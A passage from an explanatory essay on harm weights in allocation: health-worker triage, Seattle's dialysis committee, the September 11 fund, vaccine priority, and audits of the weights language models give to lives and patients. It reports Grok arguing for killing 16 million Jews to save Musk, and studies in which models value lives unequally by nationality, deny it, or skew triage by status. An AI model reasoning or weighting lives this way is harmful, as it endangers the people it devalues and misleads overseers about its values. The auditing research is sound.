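where *r* is the chance that the person recovers in time to help, *s* is the share of the help that nobody else would provide, *n* is the number of people helped and *h* is the harm each of them avoids. For the nurse, we assumed that *r* and *s* were both 1, which gave 200 units. If she has an even chance of returning in time, and colleagues could treat eight of her ten patients, the benefit falls to 20. That still breaks a tie, but it wouldn't outweigh the claim of a patient who stood to lose 125 units.

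The formula suggests when the indirect argument is strong:

- The benefit is specific, so the hospital can say who would get help and with what.
- It is large compared with the likely error in the estimate.
- It comes soon, before other events can change the result.
- Someone with no stake in the decision can verify it.
- Nobody else could easily provide the same help.

Members of the public seem to raise some of the same questions. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, participants moderately supported prioritizing the most exposed health workers for intensive care as a tiebreaker. Some objected that these workers might not return to their jobs. Others would accept that risk because nurses and doctors were already scarce.

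The other patient could object that she is losing her place because she is less useful. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* warns that judging patients by their usefulness to society is subjective and may be especially unfair to people with chronic illnesses or disabilities. But it accepts an exception for health workers, partly because their recovery lets hospitals treat more people. The hospital can answer that ignoring the ten patients would give them no weight at all. This answer is good in a single emergency but weaker if the same disabled people lose every time. It also depends on adding up the harms to the ten patients, since each of them would lose less than the patient without a bed.

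Gratitude for the risks she took, or reciprocity, is a separate reason to put the nurse first, and it would apply even if she could never work again. The Quebec and Ontario participants gave it little support, although *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* found reciprocity or solidarity in 30 percent of the public consultations it reviewed. Reciprocity is strongest as a reason when a hospital has sent someone into danger without proper protection, and then it applies to the ward's cleaner as well as the nurse. It is a much weaker reason to favour high earners, whose customers and employers have already paid them.

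### Seattle's dialysis committee

The best-known attempt to judge patients by their social worth began in Seattle with dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. According to *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010), the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients. More people than that were medically suitable, so the local medical society appointed seven anonymous volunteers to choose among them.

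Alexander (1962) described the committee in *Life* magazine. Its members agreed to consider each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. Alexander used their memories to reconstruct one meeting at which they had to choose two of five candidates. One member said that if the aim was to find the men with the most potential to serve society, a chemist and an accountant had the best education. By Sanford's account, another replied that these two had already provided for their families, so their deaths would leave less of a burden.

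The committee chose an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman who was active in his church. It passed over the chemist, the accountant and a housewife from Walla Walla, whose husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle.

The members were therefore using two measures that favored opposite candidates, a man's future contribution and the loss his death would cause others. Alexander remarked that a candidate would do well to father many children and throw away all his money. Counting the children's loss is compatible with equal consideration, but the committee had little idea how large that loss would be. One member argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six, but the surgeon asked how anyone could be sure.

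In a 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier wrote that the committee judged people by a "middle-class suburban value system" and would have had no place for a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau. In University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, Christopher Blagg, a former director of the center, estimated that the committee accepted 60 of 80 medically suitable candidates between 1962 and 1967. But many people never reached the committee. Doctors had already excluded children and anyone over 45, and a 1965 television documentary reported that patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years.

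At their first meeting, the members had discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon told Alexander that he was almost ready to vote for it. A lottery among the medically suitable patients would probably have been fairer. The members knew too little to estimate how much treating each patient would benefit others, which left only the patients' own claims to treatment, and those were equal.

The committee's lawyer raised a harder case, in which someone very rich offered to finance the whole program in return for a place for one candidate. Treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, so $150,000 a year would have paid for ten more patients. The benefit would have been specific, large, quick, easy to verify and hard to get from anyone else. The lawyer suggested that the deal might be best for everyone, but the other members disagreed.

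Their refusal is defensible, even though people could have died because of it. The nurse can't treat anyone unless she recovers, but the donor could pay for the machines no matter who got the place. The money depends on the candidate's treatment only because the donor has made that a condition. Accepting would give other donors a reason to set conditions too. The indirect argument must therefore also require that the help depend on the person being spared, not on a threat to withhold it.

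### The September 11 fund

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. The *Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2004) records payments of $7.049 billion. The families of 2,880 people killed received an average of more than $2 million each, and 2,680 injured people received an average of nearly $400,000.

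For a death, the fund's standard calculation was roughly

$$\text{award} = E + \$250{,}000 + \$100{,}000 \times d - C$$

where *E* is the income the victim's household lost, *d* is the number of surviving spouses and dependants and *C* is money from other sources, such as life insurance. To find *E*, the fund projected the victim's pay and benefits to the end of a normal working life. It then subtracted taxes, a small allowance for unemployment and what the victim would have spent on himself or herself, and converted the result to its value at the time. The $250,000 was for pain and suffering and was the same for everyone who died.

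The fund limited how much earnings affected awards. Its standard calculation ignored any income above the 98th percentile, or $231,000 a year, although families could ask for more at a hearing. It used men's figures for time spent in paid work for everyone, because men in the United States work longer on average than women. It also set a minimum award of $500,000, before deductions, for a victim with a spouse or dependants.

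Large differences remained. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, recalled a firefighter's widow who asked why she was getting a million dollars less than a banker's widow. He told her that he was calculating financial losses, not anyone's moral worth. His answer described the formula accurately, but it did not persuade many grieving families.

Feinberg's view changed. In *Imperfect Calculus for the Value of Lives* (Los Angeles Times, July 2004), he suggested sorting families into three or four income bands. The final report favored equal payments, on balance. By 2008 he had no doubt, writing in *Compensating Victims of Disaster* (Feinberg, 2008) that "all life is worth the same when it comes to public compensation".

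Congress had a practical reason to use earnings. It wanted to keep families from suing the airlines, and a banker's family could expect to win more in court than a waiter's. About 97 percent of eligible families joined the fund. Sebok (2004), in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, argued that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. That may be right, but it means richer families got more partly because they had more valuable lawsuits to give up. The final report accepted that a modest equal payment should leave families free to sue.

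Replacing a family's lost income is also a different task from deciding whom to save. For children and students, the fund generally assumed the average American wage, $32,864 in 2000. The highest income in its standard calculation was seven times that. If a developer trained rescue software to treat the fund's projected earnings as the value of each life, the software would put one high earner ahead of several students, although nobody at the fund had judged that the students' deaths mattered less.

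### Who counted as essential

In December 2020 the United States had too few Covid-19 vaccines for everyone who wanted one. A committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended an order, which states could change. Dooling, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation*, set it out:

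| Phase | Groups |
|---|---|
| 1a | 21 million health personnel; 3 million residents of long-term care homes |
| 1b | 30 million frontline essential workers; 21 million people aged 75 or over |
| 1c | 57 million other essential workers; 32 million people aged 65 to 74; 110 million younger adults with high-risk conditions |

The committee approved phases 1b and 1c by 13 votes to 1. It said frontline workers belonged in 1b because they were more exposed to the virus and because society benefited from their work.

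Exposure to infection endangers the workers themselves, so it would justify giving them priority even if their work helped nobody. The danger was clear in meatpacking, where 23 states reported 16,233 infections and 86 deaths linked to outbreaks at meat and poultry plants in April and May 2020. Workers' benefit to society is an indirect argument for priority, and its strength varied with the job. Phase 1b put a 30-year-old grocery worker ahead of a healthy 70-year-old, although 188 in every 100,000 people aged 65 to 74 had already died of Covid. That order was justified only if the worker's exposure and the benefit to customers together outweighed the older person's greater risk of dying.

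Industries lobbied to be called "essential" because so much depended on the label. The committee relied on a Department of Homeland Security list of critical workers, which was meant to show states who might be exempt from stay-at-home orders. The Intercept's *Lobbyists Mobilize for Priority Access to Coronavirus Vaccine* (2020) reported that gun makers, coal mines, stock exchanges and a perfume makers' association had lobbied to be on the list, which included the production of fragrances. Bankers, pesticide makers, zoos and press photographers then asked for early vaccination. The zoo association pointed out that the Georgia Aquarium alone cared for 100,000 animals. Caring for them benefits others if animals count, but the aquarium would also have to show that nobody could cover for its staff.

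KFF Health News' *Farmworkers, Firefighters and Flight Attendants Jockey for Vaccine Priority* quoted a lobbyist for makers of household goods, who said that one positive test could take another five to ten workers off a production line. An official could check that figure. The lobbyist also said that 1.7 million of the industry's 2.3 million employees were essential, which shows how broad the category had become. Health personnel and both groups of essential workers together came to 108 million people, nearly a third of the country's population, and priority gives little advantage when so many people have it.

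The committee narrowed the list by counting workers as frontline only if they had to be on site and within six feet of other people. It placed bank tellers and media workers in the later group. But a group that lobbies for priority can also have a good claim to it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meatpackers Press for Covid-19 Vaccine to Protect Line Workers*, industry groups asked governors on December 23 to give meat and poultry workers very high priority. Iowa made plant workers eligible from February 1, and California, Colorado and Kansas also said they would prioritise them. The outbreaks were reason enough to do so, regardless of the lobbying.

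Nebraska's governor wanted citizens and legal residents to get vaccines first. An undocumented plant worker does the same job as coworkers who are citizens or legal residents and can spread the same virus, so neither exposure nor usefulness supports that rule.

In Idaho, the philosopher Elizabeth Wakeman told the state's advisory board that vaccinating to slow transmission made more sense than ranking groups by their value to society. Food-processing workers would then come before grocery clerks, because shops have better ventilation and more room for people to keep apart. The argument is still indirect, since it counts the people a vaccinated worker would otherwise infect, but public health officials can estimate infections much more reliably than social value.

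### Pay, care and past disadvantage

An AI system that needs a number for contribution may use income because it is easy to find. But income measures what other people paid for someone's work, and the indirect argument depends on what they would lose without it. Suppose a consultant does work worth $300,000 a year to clients and charges them $290,000. If the consultant dies, the clients lose a net benefit of $10,000 a year. If a care worker dies whose work is worth $60,000 a year to her clients and who earns $25,000, they lose $35,000 a year. The consultant pays more tax, which helps everyone, but if another consultant takes over the job, the government will still collect most of that tax. Willingness to pay has the same problem, because it also uses a sum of money to measure welfare.

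Unpaid work doesn't appear in income. The September 11 fund valued homemakers by the cost of replacing the cooking, cleaning and child care they had done, but for victims with jobs it generally left such work out unless the family brought evidence of it. A father caring alone for a disabled child may meet every condition of the indirect argument, because he helps one particular person every day in a way that would be hard to replace. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* suggests a possible exception for people who are directly responsible for someone's long-term care. But *Whom Should Be Saved?* warns that dependants are hard to assess in a crisis, and that trying to do so may turn into a judgement of social worth. If a hospital can't check who cares for whom, it has a reason to restrict priority to a few roles it can verify, but not to assume that unpaid carers contribute nothing.

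Using past earnings can also widen a disadvantage. Suppose P's residents earn $80 for every $100 that Q's residents earn, and the city's software always cuts power to the district that earns less. If each blackout lowers P's earnings by 5 percent, ten blackouts lower them to about $48. Q's residents started out earning 1.25 times as much as P's and now earn more than twice as much. The software's own decisions caused the entire increase, but someone reading the records could take it as evidence that the software was right to protect Q.

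A city can avoid this problem by counting the services a district provides instead of its earnings. If Q's pumping station supplies water to both districts, a blackout in Q also harms people in P. The software should add the harm of losing water to the total at the usual weight. Once the station has a backup generator, this reason to spare Q no longer applies.

### Grok and the distant future

The indirect argument is least reliable when the benefits are huge, distant and impossible to check. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an extreme example in December 2025. Landymore's *Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person on the Planet* reports that a user asked it to choose between destroying Musk's brain and killing the world's roughly 16 million Jews. Grok chose to kill the Jews, saying that Musk's "potential long-term impact on billions" outweighed their deaths "in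 utilitarian terms". It put the limit on acceptable deaths at about half the world's population, or 4.1 billion people. In another reply, it chose to save Musk over a million homeless people and mentioned a limit of 1 billion.

Grok's reply presented this as an indirect argument but left out most of the calculation. A utilitarian who counted everyone equally would ask how much of Musk's work other people would do without him, and would also count the future contributions of the 16 million, who include doctors, engineers and parents. The reply included the future effects of Musk's life but left out those of everyone else's, which in practice gives him a higher harm weight.

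Even a complete calculation would depend on guesses. Suppose saving Musk gave each of the world's 8.26 billion people a one in 500 chance of avoiding an early death. That would be worth about 16.5 million lives, slightly more than the 16 million lost. At one in 1,000, it would be worth only about 8.3 million. Nobody could tell which figure was closer to the truth, or whether the effect would be positive at all, yet whether 16 million people died would depend on which one was used. Those deaths would be immediate and certain. Many people would also reject the trade whatever the numbers, because it involves killing people, whereas the hospital was only deciding whom to treat.

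Grok did not answer consistently. When Gizmodo's *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk's Brain* (2025) repeated the test, the chatbot chose to destroy Musk's brain, contrary to the article's headline. It gave the same answer when the reporter added that Grok would be destroyed too. Single replies show that a model can produce such an argument, but measuring how it usually weighs one group against another takes many systematic comparisons.

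## The weights language models already apply, and how to measure them

Economists have ways to infer harm weights from an allocation rule's decisions, and researchers have recently begun to use similar methods on language models.

### From decisions to weights

Hu and Chen's proof that any set of decisions implies a set of weights rests on a simple condition. Suppose a planner has shared out a limited supply of something so that weighted welfare is as high as possible. Moving a little of it from one person to another can't raise the total any further, so weight times gain must be the same for everyone:

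$$w_i \times m_i = k, \quad \text{so} \quad w_i = \frac{k}{m_i}$$

where *m* is what a person would gain from slightly more and *k* is a constant that depends on the size of the budget. The less a person would gain from a little more, the higher the weight the planner must have given them.

Suppose the city has 1,100 home batteries and gives them to 600 of P's 1,000 residents and 500 of Q's 5,000. Within each district, it starts with the residents who would otherwise suffer most in a blackout. The last battery in P spares its owner 8 units of harm, and the last one in Q spares its owner 5. If the city considers this split optimal, then 8 times P's weight equals 5 times Q's. If the weights add up to 1, P's is about 0.38 and Q's is about 0.62. A resident of Q therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a resident of P, even though residents of P were six times as likely to get a battery.

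If the last battery in Q really spared its owner 8 units of harm, the weights would be equal. An analyst who underestimates that harm by 3 units will therefore report a bias towards Q that doesn't exist.

A single choice reveals less about the weights than a whole allocation does. If the city gives a battery to someone in Q who would be spared 5 units, and refuses one to someone in P who would be spared 8, then Q's weight is at least 1.6 times P's, but it could be 50 times P's. To estimate the ratio more precisely, an analyst needs many choices with different amounts at stake on each side.

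### Who benefits and who is valued

In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) extended this kind of inference to rules that rank people by many characteristics at once. They applied it to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme.

They first used experimental data to estimate how much each kind of household gained from the programme in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then wrote the value of enrolling a household as

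$$\Delta S = \mu \times (\Delta c + \lambda_1 \Delta h + \lambda_2 \Delta s + C)$$

where the three Δ terms in brackets are the gains in consumption, health and schooling, the λs are the values of health and schooling relative to consumption, and *C* is a fixed value of being enrolled at all. The household's weight is μ (mu). Finally, they searched for the weights and values that made the programme's actual ranking of households as probable as possible.

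The programme's ranking fits a weight on indigenous households 11.7 percent lower than the weight on other households, even though indigenous households were more likely to get the programme. They gained so much more from it than others did that equal weights would have put them further ahead.

The ranking is also consistent with giving extra weight to poorer, larger and less educated households. The implied weight fell by 0.14 percent for each 1 percent increase in income, rose by 5.7 percent for each extra person in the household, and was 32.8 percent lower if the head of the household had a high-school education. Björkegren and colleagues' 2021 survey of Mexican residents implied similar priorities.

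This does not show that officials decided to count indigenous families for less, since they may not have known how much those families would gain. The weights also depend on what the analyst measures. Any outcome left out of the formula is treated as having no value, and if a racially biased official sets the ranking but the analyst leaves out race, the bias can appear as a preference about income. Valuing different measured outcomes can also change which group comes first. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that someone who cared only about schooling should put richer households first, while someone who cared only about health should prioritize indigenous households.

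The method also needs an experiment that includes people the programme would normally exclude, since otherwise nobody knows what they would have gained. Researchers studying a chatbot don't need such an experiment, because they can invent the people and state what each one would gain or lose.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this on a large scale in February 2025. An exchange rate, in their sense, is the number of lives in one group that a model treats as equal to one life in another. They calculated it in four steps:

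1. They showed a model two outcomes, such as a number of lives saved in one country and a number saved in another, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.
2. They gave each outcome a utility that varies at random around an average μ with variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the answers. The chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

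$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

3. For each country, they fitted a curve that relates the utility to the number of lives, *N*:

$$U(N) = a \ln(N) + b$$

4. They found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same height.

By this method, GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

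These figures come from GPT-4o alone. The wider study covered 500 varied outcomes and 23 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and various versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The largest models' choices were very consistent. In fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes did a model pick *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and then *z* over *x*. GPT-4o's rankings barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

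A cross-post of *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, gives GPT-4o's full ranking of nationalities as Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. That is close to the reverse of their order by income, and so of what willingness to pay would produce, and it doesn't follow power either. Nobody has shown where the ranking came from, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect the training text. Pooled human feedback, which favours whoever supplies the most labels, may also play a part.

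The size of an exchange rate is harder to interpret than the ranking. Suppose the curves for Japan and the United States both have a slope *a* of 0.5, and Japan's curve is 1.15 higher. One Japanese life then equals about ten American lives, because 0.5 × ln(10) is about 1.15. If the two variances add up to 1, the model picks one Japanese life over one American life about 87 percent of the time. With a slope of 1, that percentage would stay the same, but the exchange rate would fall to about three to one. A rate of ten to one can therefore reflect both a preference between nationalities and a weak response to the number of lives.

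The curve also fits poorly with equal consideration even when everyone has the same nationality. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100, although the second step saves ten times as many people.

The question is also ambiguous because it asks which state of the world is preferable without specifying what happens to the people in the other option. A model could treat it as a choice between two pieces of good news, and a rescue may seem like better news in a place where rescues are rarer. If so, the answers partly reflect what the model has learned about the world, and the gaps might be smaller if the question specified who would die.

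### The same choice in a different task

People usually ask a chatbot to write something or help with a decision, and rarely ask it to choose between two sets of lives with nothing else in the conversation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task surrounding such a choice changes it, using more than 1.2 million choices from five models: two versions of Llama, one of Qwen, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task.

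One part of the study covered 50 outcomes, including one death averted in each of seven world regions, sums of money, and world events such as nuclear war. The broad order hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, and the order of outcomes involving human life was among the least stable. For Qwen, the correlation among those outcomes fell to 0.42 between the two tasks that differed most.

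Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

The largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if they differ only by chance, so 2.47 somewhat exaggerates the effect of the task. Two tasks picked at random differed by a factor of about 1.55. Chance doesn't explain all of the variation, though. In a separate test in which models ranked countries on traits such as culture and democracy, changing the task significantly changed the larger Llama's choices in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording the question and 5 percent for changing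 the randomness of the model's output.

These results are evidence against a model having one fixed exchange rate between groups. They also suggest that the bare question isn't neutral, because it produced some of the most unusual rankings. They cast much less doubt on large gaps between groups. Mazeika and colleagues count lives whereas Trhlik and colleagues divide utilities, so the factor of 2.47 doesn't carry over exactly. But if a rate of ten to one varied by about that much, it would range from roughly 6 to 16, and the model would favour the same group every time. A rate of 1.5 to one would range from about 0.95 to 2.4, so the favoured group could change with the task.

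Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether a new task changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the reader expects. The difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, though it may not matter much to someone who loses out in a decision.

### Do the rankings affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, also ranked lives coherently by religion and nationality. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

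A panel of other language models, which hadn't been told about the prizes, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, the panel preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. So the models could do better work, but the chance to save the lives they had ranked higher didn't improve it.

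This is good evidence that the rankings don't act as incentives, but weaker evidence about allocation. A system that assigns ambulances applies a harm weight when it chooses between patients, regardless of how much effort the task gets.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) comes closer to testing how models allocate resources. In its simulation, a language model repeatedly assigns paid work to a community of smaller models that differ in ability. Many of the allocators strongly favoured efficiency over an equal distribution. This doesn't show that they gave able workers a higher weight, because an allocator that weighted all workers equally but counted only output would also send more work to those who made better use of it.

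The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* runs similar comparisons on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, though it doesn't compare lives. It tests which countries the models trust and whose growing influence they would welcome. The answers don't measure how the models weigh harms, since a model can distrust a government and still give its citizens' deaths full weight.

### Changing only the patient

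Medical studies offer a more realistic test. Researchers write a case, change only the patient's income or social group, and see whether the advice changes. Omar and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025) did this with nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended advanced scans significantly more often for patients with high incomes. They sent patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care more often, and recommended mental-health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

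*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) tested the kinds of influence that hospitals worry about most. In 30,618 trials, GPT-5 was asked to choose which of two patients should get a resource such as a fast-track appointment or a place in a home-monitoring programme. Every prompt described the two patients as having the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The table shows how each label changed a patient's chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar patient without it, from a baseline of 50 percent.

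| Patient | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| High-status job | Hourly or service job | −19.5 |
| Friend of the hospital's leadership | No connection | −19.4 |
| Major donor | Not a donor | −18.0 |
| Large public following | Not publicly known | −16.1 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service job | −2.6 |
| Black | White | +16.3 |
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 |

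Hospitals have often favoured donors and well-connected patients. GPT-5 disfavoured them, so status still affected its choices. But it didn't consistently favour the worse off, since an unemployed patient fared slightly worse than one with an hourly job.

These percentages show how reliably GPT-5 chose one kind of patient over another, not the size of the weights it applied. When two patients stand to gain the same amount, a consistent chooser would reject the donor every time, whether it gave donors a weight of 0.99 or 0.1 relative to 1 for other patients. The model also couldn't suggest tossing a coin or asking a doctor, so it had to break thousands of ties on something other than need.

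In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) had models advise one patient at a time. The patient always reported two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which call for urgent examination. Wong then added one sentence about the patient's job, housing or insurance and recorded how often each model recommended the emergency room in 30 replies per version. In a second test, the only clue to income was a US ZIP code from a rich or poor area.

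| Model | Lowest emergency-room rate | Highest emergency-room rate | Extra referrals from poor ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (lives in a nicer area) | 73% (public housing) | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance, works in finance) | 100% (uninsured) | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 2.0 points |

Gemini and Claude sent the poorer patients to the emergency room more often. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear pattern by wealth, because the patients with the lowest and highest rates both lacked insurance. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen similarly recommended transferring uninsured patients more often.

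The models' answers may reflect an assumption that a poor patient can't get an appointment with a specialist, which would make the emergency room the safe choice. Wong thinks this is more likely than the models giving extra weight to the poor. The assumption is often right in the United States, but it doesn't explain why Gemini failed to send many of the richer patients to the emergency room, though they had the same dangerous symptoms and also needed urgent care.

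Gaps may be smaller where doctors have already settled on a rule. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a tool that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily for answers based on medical literature. Across 100 emergency cases and 20 patient labels, its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent, but its advice on mental-health screening varied sharply with the label.

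### Telling weights from beliefs and unstable prompts

An unequal choice can come from an unequal harm weight, from a belief that one person needs more help, or from how the prompt is written. An auditor can check the effect of the prompt first, since this only takes more prompts. Gandhi and Balas found that GPT-5 chose the patient who came first 76.6 percent of the time, so they had to average over both positions. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) suggests also stating a fact about the patient both positively and negatively. If "has stable housing" and "has no stable housing" both make a model rate the case as more severe, the word "housing" is probably affecting the rating more than the patient's circumstances are.

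A real effect should also appear in most of the comparisons where one would expect it. GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 2 points between poor and rich ZIP codes was statistically significant, but it went in the expected direction in only two of the six pairs, while Gemini's did so in all six.

Beliefs are harder to rule out. One way is to ask the model to rate how bad the harm is. Gemini's average severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 for every description of the patient's job, housing or insurance, so it wasn't treating the poor patient's headache as more dangerous. It may still have assumed that the patient had no access to a specialist. An auditor could test this by stating in every version that the patient has an appointment with a neurologist tomorrow. If the gap disappears, a belief about access was causing it.

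The same approach would help with exchange rates. A model might choose to save a Nigerian because Nigerians are younger on average and so have more years left to live. Asking about years of life instead of lives would remove that reason.

A model may not treat two patients as equally needy even when the prompt describes their needs as equal. In Gandhi and Balas's study, the penalty for a high-status job was largest when the benefit at stake was financial support from a hospital foundation. The model may have treated the job as a sign that the patient needed the money less, despite the prompt. A gap that remains when the prompt specifies equal needs therefore suggests an unequal weight but doesn't prove it.

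An auditor also cannot rely on the reasons a model gives. Gemini's advice to patients changed with the ZIP code they gave, but none of its 2,100 replies to these patients mentioned income, cost, access or location.

If the gap remains after these checks, the auditor can measure the weight by varying how much each patient would gain. Suppose the patient with an hourly job would gain 10 units from the appointment. The auditor raises the donor's gain until the model chooses each patient half the time. If that happens at 12.5 units, the donor's weight is 10 ÷ 12.5, or 0.8 of the other patient's. This is the same calculation as with the batteries, except that the auditor sets the gains instead of estimating them.

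A measurement of these weights holds only for the model version and kind of task tested. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the values of 12 leading models from their choices in 50 medical cases in January 2026, then ran the same cases on GPT-5.6 in July. The results suggested that these values are specific to a model version, so a hospital that updates its software needs a new audit.

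The cause of a gap also affects what might fix it. Better information about the patient might help if a model wrongly assumes that the patient can't see a specialist. But if the model gives the patient a different weight, someone has to decide whether that weight is justified and, if not, how to remove it. Wong told the models to ignore job, insurance and address and to judge urgency by the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. This eliminated Claude's gap between descriptions of the patient and cut Gemini's from 50 points to 17. It also halved Gemini's average gap between rich and poor ZIP codes, but the gap grew in the San Francisco Bay Area.

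## How organised influence becomes a weight, and whether it can be defended

Officials choose many of the weights in public allocation rules, whereas nobody seems to have chosen the weights that language models apply to donors or uninsured patients. Groups affected by the public rules can try to change the officials' minds. Organised pressure is a group's deliberate effort to change a rule in its favour through lobbying, money, litigation, threats or publicity. Economists have worked out how this pressure can act like a harm weight, and some economists and philosophers have defended the results.

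### Who gets organised

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest isn't enough to make people act together. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is stronger in a large group, where one person's effort makes little difference.

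The textbook *International Trade Theory and Policy* gives an example in which protection from imports brings each textile firm an extra $1 million and costs each of 100 million consumers $2. The consumers lose $200 million in total, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon fighting over $2. A firm would gladly hire a lobbyist to gain $1 million.

By this logic, P should organise before Q. Suppose the burden of running a campaign is equivalent to 30 units of harm. Six residents of P, who stand to lose 6 units each, could share that burden and still come out ahead, while in Q it would take 31 people. That may be a good thing, since a majority vote doesn't measure how much P's residents stand to lose.

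Q could still organise first. Olson thought a member with a large enough stake might pay for a whole campaign alone, as might a factory owner in Q who would lose 50 units in a blackout. He also thought large associations could attract members with private benefits, such as insurance, and spend some of the dues on lobbying. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, showed that a large group can even have the advantage if effort becomes much harder the more each person does, because its members can share the work. So we can't tell from a group's size alone whether it will organise.

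### From contributions to harm weights

Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, take it as given which groups have organised and ask what a government will do in response. They designed their model for tariffs. Each organised group lets the government know, usually without saying so openly, how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government wants contributions to pay for its next campaign, but it also cares about general welfare, because voters do. It chooses the policy with the highest value of

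$$G = C + a \times W$$

where *C* is total contributions, *W* is everyone's total welfare, and *a* is how many units of contributions the government would give up for one more unit of welfare.

Suppose that only Q has organised, that *a* is 2, and that paying one unit in contributions is as bad for a resident as one unit of harm. Then:

1. Without contributions, the government cuts off Q, because this does 5,000 units of harm and cutting off P does 6,000.
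2. Moving the blackout to P adds 1,000 units of harm. The government counts this as a loss of 2,000, so it needs at least 2,000 in contributions to agree.
3. Q's residents would pay up to 5,000 to keep their power. They offer slightly more than 2,000, and the government accepts.

Each resident of Q pays about 0.4 units to avoid losing 1. Each resident of P loses 6.

The harm weights follow from how much the group is willing to pay. Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, show that when a policy changes slightly, a group changes its contribution by exactly as much as the policy changes its members' welfare. The government therefore acts as if Q's welfare had taken the place of the contributions in its formula:

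$$W_Q + a(W_P + W_Q) = (1 + a)W_Q + aW_P$$

People in the organised group have a weight of 1 + *a*, and everyone else has a weight of *a*. If *a* is 2, the weights are 3 and 2, so a resident of Q counts 1.5 times as much as a resident of P. Cutting off Q now scores 15,000 and cutting off P scores 12,000. This is the same multiplier as in the original power-cut example, although nobody in the government decided that Q's residents mattered more. Any value of *a* below 5 would move the blackout to P.

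Groups can have more influence than the sums they pay suggest. Q's residents paid about 2,000 to avoid 5,000 units of harm. Grossman and Helpman (2000) report in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* that groups in their later model of elections rarely give more than the minimum needed to have an effect.

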